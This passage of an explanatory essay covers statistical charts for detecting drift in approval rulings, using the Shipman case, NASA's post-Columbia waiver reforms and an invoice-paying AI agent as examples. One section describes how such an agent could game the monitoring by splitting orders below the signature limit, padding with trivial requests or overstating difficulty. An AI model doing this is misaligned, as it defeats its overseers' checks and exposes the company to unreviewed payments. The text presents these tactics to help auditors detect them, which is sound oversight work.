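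Researchers at Imperial College London tried the method on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Twelve of them signalled, including Shipman. An investigation of the other 11 found many deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rate nearly 300 innocent ones would have signalled, even though the researchers had adjusted for patients' ages and widened the limits to allow for differences they couldn't measure. Spiegelhalter and Best concluded that such charts were feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool for further investigation.

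*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a related test in a more ordinary setting, to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Across 83 hospital-years, the test gave six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports, an established standard, had identified five at two hospitals. The state's reports are also a statistical judgement, so this close agreement doesn't prove that either was right.

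### Telling changed reviewers from a change of reviewers

When a chart signals, the reviewers may have loosened, or laxer people may be doing more of the reviewing. The log can separate the two if it records who made each ruling. Suppose the clerk and the contractor share the work:

| | Share of rulings, last year | Share, this year | Lenient rate, last year | Lenient rate, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
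| Clerk | 80% | 50% | 3% | 6% |
| Contractor | 20% | 50% | 13% | 14% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 5% | 10% |

The effect of who reviews is the sum of each reviewer's change in share multiplied by their average rate over the two years. The clerk contributes −30% × 4.5% and the contractor +30% × 13.5%, for a total of 2.7 percentage points. The effect of changes in the reviewers' own rates is the sum of each change multiplied by that reviewer's average share. This is 65% × 3 points for the clerk plus 35% × 1 point for the contractor, or 2.3 points. The two effects add up to the full five-point rise, slightly more than half of which came from giving the contractor more work.

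These components are much less certain than the total. If the contractor made 40 of last year's 200 audited rulings, his 13% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the change from 13% to 14% could easily be chance. The contractor may also have received harder requests, so the rates need the same adjustment for difficulty that Steiner and colleagues made for surgeons.

Suppose five reviewers each serve a year and never change their minds, but each starts a little more lenient than the last because they learn the job from the current list of permissions. The calculation would attribute the whole rise to who reviews and none to reviewers changing. A manager might conclude that she had hired badly, when the standard had drifted with every handover. To detect this, she could compare reviewers' first audited rulings by start date, a comparison missing from the GitHub study. If later reviewers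 start out more lenient, either the company is recruiting different people or newcomers are inheriting a looser standard. Having newcomers make provisional rulings before they see any precedent would help to tell which.

### Charts for model reviewers

When the reviewer is a model, the date of the most important change is often known, because it is the date the company replaced one model with another. A CUSUM would be a slow way to find out what changed with the replacement. The technical review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing two systems item by item, because the matched differences leave less uncertainty than two separate averages.

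For example, suppose a company runs 400 borderline reference requests through the old reviewer and the new one, and they disagree on 42. If the two are equally lenient, the disagreements should split about evenly. Suppose the new reviewer approves 30 requests that the old one refused and refuses 12 that the old one approved. Equally lenient reviewers would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1% of the time. Because model rulings vary between runs, the company should repeat the comparison before relying on a close result.

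The running charts are more useful for changes without a date, such as a new kind of request or a gradual build-up of precedents in the material a model receives. They need audited rulings, but random samples of an agent's work contain few bad requests. Jarmak describes a sample of 100 items with 95 routine ones, three borderline ones and two defects. If the grader misses one of the two defects, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. Sampling 40 of each kind would give steadier figures, but the analyst would then have to reweight them to match real traffic. Drawing 40 defects also requires knowing in advance which items are defective, so for an approval log most of the defects would have to be reference cases.

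Agreement between two model reviewers does not show that their standards have held. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time. An approval chart based on a second model's opinion would stay flat if both models had become equally lenient.

### What the charts miss

The calculations so far started from a lenient-ruling rate of 5%, and the delay grows quickly when lenient rulings are rarer. For a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with the same threshold of 4, the average delay is about 8,500 audited rulings. A company can't wait that long when the approvals are among the most dangerous, such as permission to delete a database, and would do better to investigate each lenient ruling.

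A chart can miss a slow change if its expected rate keeps moving. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) describes a method for monitoring deaths after heart surgery that re-estimates the expected death rate as new results arrive. Steiner and colleagues point out that this helps if the first estimate was poor but may allow small, gradual changes to go undetected.

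Suppose the rate of lenient rulings rises by one percentage point a year from 5%, and every January the company sets the expected rate to last year's rate and tests for a doubling. When last year's rate is 10%, the total tends to climb only if this year's rate exceeds 14.5%, but this year's rate is only 11%. The increase is too small in every other year as well, so the chart would signal only by chance while the rate tripled over a decade. If the company instead kept the expected rate at 5%, the total would tend to climb once the true rate passed about 7%, in the third year. Re-estimating the expected rate each year repeats the reviewers' mistake of comparing each case with the last one approved.

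Gaps in the log can create a trend or hide one. If the auditor finds ten lenient rulings in 200, and the software then stops recording 100 refusals, the same ten rulings become ten in 100 and the rate appears to double. Standing permissions can make the rate appear to fall. If one covers 80 of the 200 requests, including eight of the ten that reviewers used to approve wrongly, the log shows two lenient rulings in 120, or 1.7%, although the agent still makes the other eight payments every quarter without a signature. To avoid this, the auditor should sample payments as well as rulings and count any payment made under a standing permission as a continuing approval.

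An agent can also change what the chart measures, whether or not it intends to deceive. If its training or instructions reward approvals, it may come to favor the kinds of request that get through. It could split a $1,900 order into two $950 invoices, which need no ruling. It could also send more trivial requests. Since one lenient ruling outweighs about 13 correct ones, 13 harmless requests for each bad one are enough to stop the total from climbing. Risk adjustment raises that number to about 34 if reviewers wrongly approve only 2% of trivial requests, but it relies on someone judging how difficult each request is. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon can inflate a patient's recorded risk through subjective factors, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. An agent that describes its own requests could overstate their difficulty in the same way.

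Jarmak recommends tracking how a measure relates to an independent check on quality, since the measure can keep improving after quality has peaked. For the invoice agent, a suitable check is the total of unsigned payments above $1,000 that left the company's bank account. This total doesn't depend on how the agent words a request or on which requests reach a reviewer. But it wouldn't reveal the two $950 invoices, so someone would also have to add up payments by supplier and order.

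## Deciding what to do when a trend is found

Suppose the finance director's chart has signalled and her auditor compares two full years of rulings. He finds 40 lenient rulings in 800 from last year and 80 in 800 from this year. She can't tell from the doubling whether the reviewers have loosened or, if they have, whether the old limit was right.

Finding out takes time, and the agent still has bills to pay. She could leave existing permissions in force, allow no new exceptions, and set a date for an answer. The ban on new exceptions matters as much as the date, because the date can slip. After STS-112 lost foam, NASA's control board set a deadline but postponed it until after two more launches.

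### Four checks, cheapest first

The auditor first checks the log for errors, because they are the easiest explanation to rule out and can spoil every later check. He looks for gaps, duplicates and changes in what the software records. He finds that after an update in June the software logged 40 rulings twice, including 12 lenient ones. Without the duplicates, this year's figure is 68 lenient rulings in 760. He then recodes a sample of last year's rulings, without looking at his earlier verdicts, to check whether his own idea of what counts as lenient has changed. Matching verdicts would suggest that it hasn't.

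A falling waiver count needs the same scrutiny. According to the news report *Backstop*, about 6,000 waivers were in place when Columbia was lost, and the shuttle Discovery had some 300 as NASA prepared to resume flights. Managers said they were reducing the number by fixing the underlying problems. But rewriting a requirement so nobody needs a waiver also lowers the count. The total alone therefore doesn't measure how much safer the shuttle became.

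Next, the auditor checks the case mix by comparing like with like:

| Requests | Lenient rulings last year | Lenient rulings this year | Expected this year at last year's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 14 in 700 (2%) | 13 in 610 (2%) | 12 |
| Borderline | 26 in 100 (26%) | 55 in 150 (37%) | 39 |
| All | 40 in 800 (5%) | 68 in 760 (9%) | 51 |

If nothing had changed, 760 rulings would have included 38 lenient ones. Harder requests account for about 13 of the 30 extra lenient rulings, which leaves 17. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about 4% of the time. "Borderline" is also a rough category, so it could hide a further shift in difficulty.

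Blind re-scoring controls for changes in the difficulty of requests by having today's reviewers rule on old ones. The auditor takes last year's 100 borderline requests, removes the dates and original rulings, and mixes them with new requests. Using the current list of permissions, today's reviewers wrongly approve 37 of the old requests, compared with 26 last year. Of the 23 verdicts that changed, 17 changed to a wrong approval and six changed from one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if strictness had stayed the same.

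A separate group of reviewers gets the same requests with only the finance policy, and wrongly approves 27. This suggests that the reviewers' own judgement has hardly changed and that the accumulated permissions caused the loosening. An outside accountant also scores a mix of old and new requests without knowing which year each came from. If she agrees with the auditor equally often for both years, his standard probably hasn't changed.

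Finally, the director checks whether anybody decided to change the standard, and on what evidence. She looks for a policy, a name and a date. If she finds none, the change is drift, but if there was a decision, she still has to judge it and its evidence.

NASA made such a decision after Columbia. Engineers couldn't stop the fuel tank from shedding all debris, so NASA tried to limit the debris to what the orbiter could survive. In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an outside panel appointed to check NASA's preparations, found that the limits given to the tank project did not match what engineers later determined the orbiter could tolerate. Discovery flew in July, and its tank shed several unexpectedly large pieces of foam. According to NASA (2007), the large pieces came off at a point in the ascent when they posed little risk, and the most probable cause of the largest problem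 was one nobody had recognised before. NASA removed the foam ramp involved before the next flight.

So an open decision backed by two years of testing was still partly wrong. One advantage over the earlier drift was that NASA had stated a limit and installed cameras that could show when the tank exceeded it.

### The same log, two endings

Deciding whether to keep the looser standard requires evidence beyond the ruling counts. Suppose a manager's signature takes ten minutes and costs the company about $8.

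The auditor contacts known suppliers about all 1,200 unsigned payments the agent has made to them for between $1,000 and $2,000. Every supplier confirms the invoice and the payment. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of bad payments could be as high as 0.25%. The average payment is $1,400, so the expected loss is at most $3.50 per payment, which is less than half the cost of a signature.

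Based on this evidence, the director raises the limit to $2,000 for known suppliers with a contract or a matching order. She doesn't extend it to new suppliers, because the auditor tested no payments to them, so that part of the October permission ends. She records her reasons in the new policy, which expires in a year unless she renews it. The review happens sooner if two bad payments come to light, since a fraudster who learns of the new limit could send invoices for $1,950. Once the new policy takes effect, the auditor measures new rulings against it. She still counts the earlier ones as lenient, because the $1,000 limit applied when the reviewers made them.

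Now suppose the auditor checks 300 unsigned payments and finds six bad ones. The agent paid four invoices twice and sent two payments to bank accounts the suppliers didn't recognise. All six had matching purchase orders, but since May another team's software had been generating orders automatically, so a match had become weak evidence that a payment was correct.

Payments average $1,500, so a 2% rate of bad payments means an expected loss of $30 per payment. Even at 0.7%, the bottom of the usual 95% range, the loss is about $11. If a signature would catch most of these errors, it is worth the $8 it costs, and the director returns the limit to $1,000.

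She withdraws the three permissions from the agent's settings, because if she only reminded the reviewers, they would still see the $2,000 baseline. The re-scoring gives her little reason to retrain anyone. A month later she uses reference cases to check whether the change has worked. If she thinks a signature on the $1,040 cleaning bill is pointless, she can still exempt that bill by name in the policy itself.

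### Who can act on a trend

A reviewer can refuse the next request but usually can't withdraw what a predecessor allowed. The auditor can only report the trend, and the director, who can act on it, may also be under pressure to pay suppliers on time.

NASA had this conflict on a much larger scale. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle programme controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. It also found plenty of safety data, but spread over several databases with no convenient way to combine them. The Board proposed an independent technical authority (recommendation R7.5-1) that would own the standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also analyse trends, from single subsystems up to the whole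 enterprise. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA made its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, the technical authority in November 2004. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) presents him as providing the opposing argument that was missing when managers discussed Columbia's readiness to fly. He delegated his powers to named experts through "warrants" covering 26 areas, including every major shuttle system, and paid for their work from a budget outside the programmes. NASA also reduced the share of shuttle safety funding that shuttle managers controlled from about 99% to about 70%.

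The authority took over waivers as the Board had asked, but NASA's plan assigned improvements to trend analysis to the safety office. The authority's experts also had many existing waivers to work through before Discovery's launch. In *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight*, Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said the team was very close to finishing but might not get through them all by launch day.

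The Return to Flight Task Group concluded that NASA had a mature plan for the reorganisation, which was all the Board had required before the next flight. Its view of the actual changes was "mixed". Some people inside NASA still opposed the technical authority, and the group thought it would take time to see whether the process could withstand their resistance.

Seven members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group objected to how the group had reached its verdicts. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) states that assessments taken "one-at-a-time" might leave an impression of accomplishment without giving a comprehensive picture. Evaluators, like reviewers, can therefore miss an overall pattern by judging each item separately.

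The original arrangement did not last long. In August 2005, a month after Discovery's launch, NASA approved a new management policy that made the directors of its space centres responsible for engineering, while separate headquarters managers ran the programmes. NASA planned to move the technical authority into this structure by March 2006 and said this would still satisfy R7.5-1. The change kept engineers outside the programmes' chain of command, but the Rogers Commission had found in 1986 that loyalty to a centre could also keep people from reporting safety problems outside it.

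Later rules addressed some of the remaining conflicts. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, the organisations that agreed to a requirement must also agree to any waiver of it, unless NASA has formally delegated that power. They must also tell the next level up about waivers that could affect that level. Under NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an engineer who also has programme duties can't decide on a waiver unless a technical authority without such duties agrees, because "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". These rules would have made it harder for one manager to impose a launch constraint and then waive it six times.

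It is unclear from the later history whether the reform worked. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to keep the structure and the independent funding. In February 2026, however, NASA reported that its outside safety panel had listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel called for assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven who had objected in 2005.

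Boeing's Starliner capsule had several thruster failures on its way to the space station during its 2024 crewed test flight. A separate investigation into the flight found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, Aerospace America reported. An independent authority exists to resist that kind of pressure, but the finding alone doesn't establish whether the authority failed or others overruled it.

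The shuttle's record isn't enough to settle the question either. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that was about 67%.

### Looking across an AI agent's history

AI developers and governments have begun to look beyond single actions, but reviewing what an agent does over time doesn't necessarily mean examining who allowed it. In July 2026 OpenAI described monitoring sequences of actions by a long-running agent, which can catch a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps. However, this monitoring concerns the agent's present behaviour. If a succession of reviewers has loosened an agent's permissions, the agent may make full use of them without showing anything unusual in its sequence of actions.

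In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who stays for months could read old rulings as well as test current models. This would amount to trend-level review only if the evaluator had access to the decision logs, including refusals, and compared them with the standard in force before the first exception.

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Together, the audit reports could show a trend that a single inspection can't, if auditors keep their methods comparable from year to year. But a developer that loosened its policy every year and followed each version would pass an audit that only checks compliance with the current policy. To detect the loosening, the 2030 auditor would need the 2028 policy and a sample of rulings from both years.

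### When trend-level review goes wrong

A company that runs thirty charts, each with a false alarm every 18 months or so, gets one about every 18 days. If most investigations find nothing, the people who receive the alarms will learn to dismiss them, as the nurses in Brandwine's comparison did. A manager who stops reading the alerts has in effect raised the threshold without telling anyone. Doing the easiest checks first limits the effort spent on each alarm. The company should also record what each investigation found, so that if it decides to raise the threshold, it can do so openly and know what it is giving up.

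Rules can also stay the same when they should change. Once every departure from $1,000 counts against the reviewers, nobody has much reason to suggest that the limit is too low, even if the evidence has changed. A central authority with a backlog makes this worse. Fixed review dates help because they oblige the director to consider the limit even when no one has complained. The review has to allow for either raising or lowering the limit, and she should look at refusals and delays as well as losses.

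The auditor who checks reviewers for drift can drift too. Suppose the true rate of lenient rulings stays at 10%, but each year the auditor stops marking a tenth of the cases he would have marked as lenient the year before. After four years his figures will have fallen to 6.6%, and the director may wrongly conclude that her reviewers have improved. If the true rate instead rose to about 15% over the same period, his figures would stay at about 10%.

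The Board's design is open to this objection. The technical authority it proposed would have granted waivers, defined anomalies and analysed the trends in both, which is close to reviewing its own decisions. The Board also recommended a separate safety organisation under headquarters, which could have acted as a check. NASA deliberately left safety offices at the centres instead, and the Return to Flight Task Group sympathised with its reasons.

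The most direct remedy is to have an outsider re-score cases. Each year, someone who doesn't work with the auditor could score a random sample of his cases, along with some from his first year, using the written policy and without seeing his verdicts. The outsider may be lenient herself, but if she is equally lenient on old and new cases, that would not by itself create a trend. If the company replaces her, the new scorer should start with the same old cases, so that a difference between the two scorers isn't mistaken for a change in the auditor's rulings.
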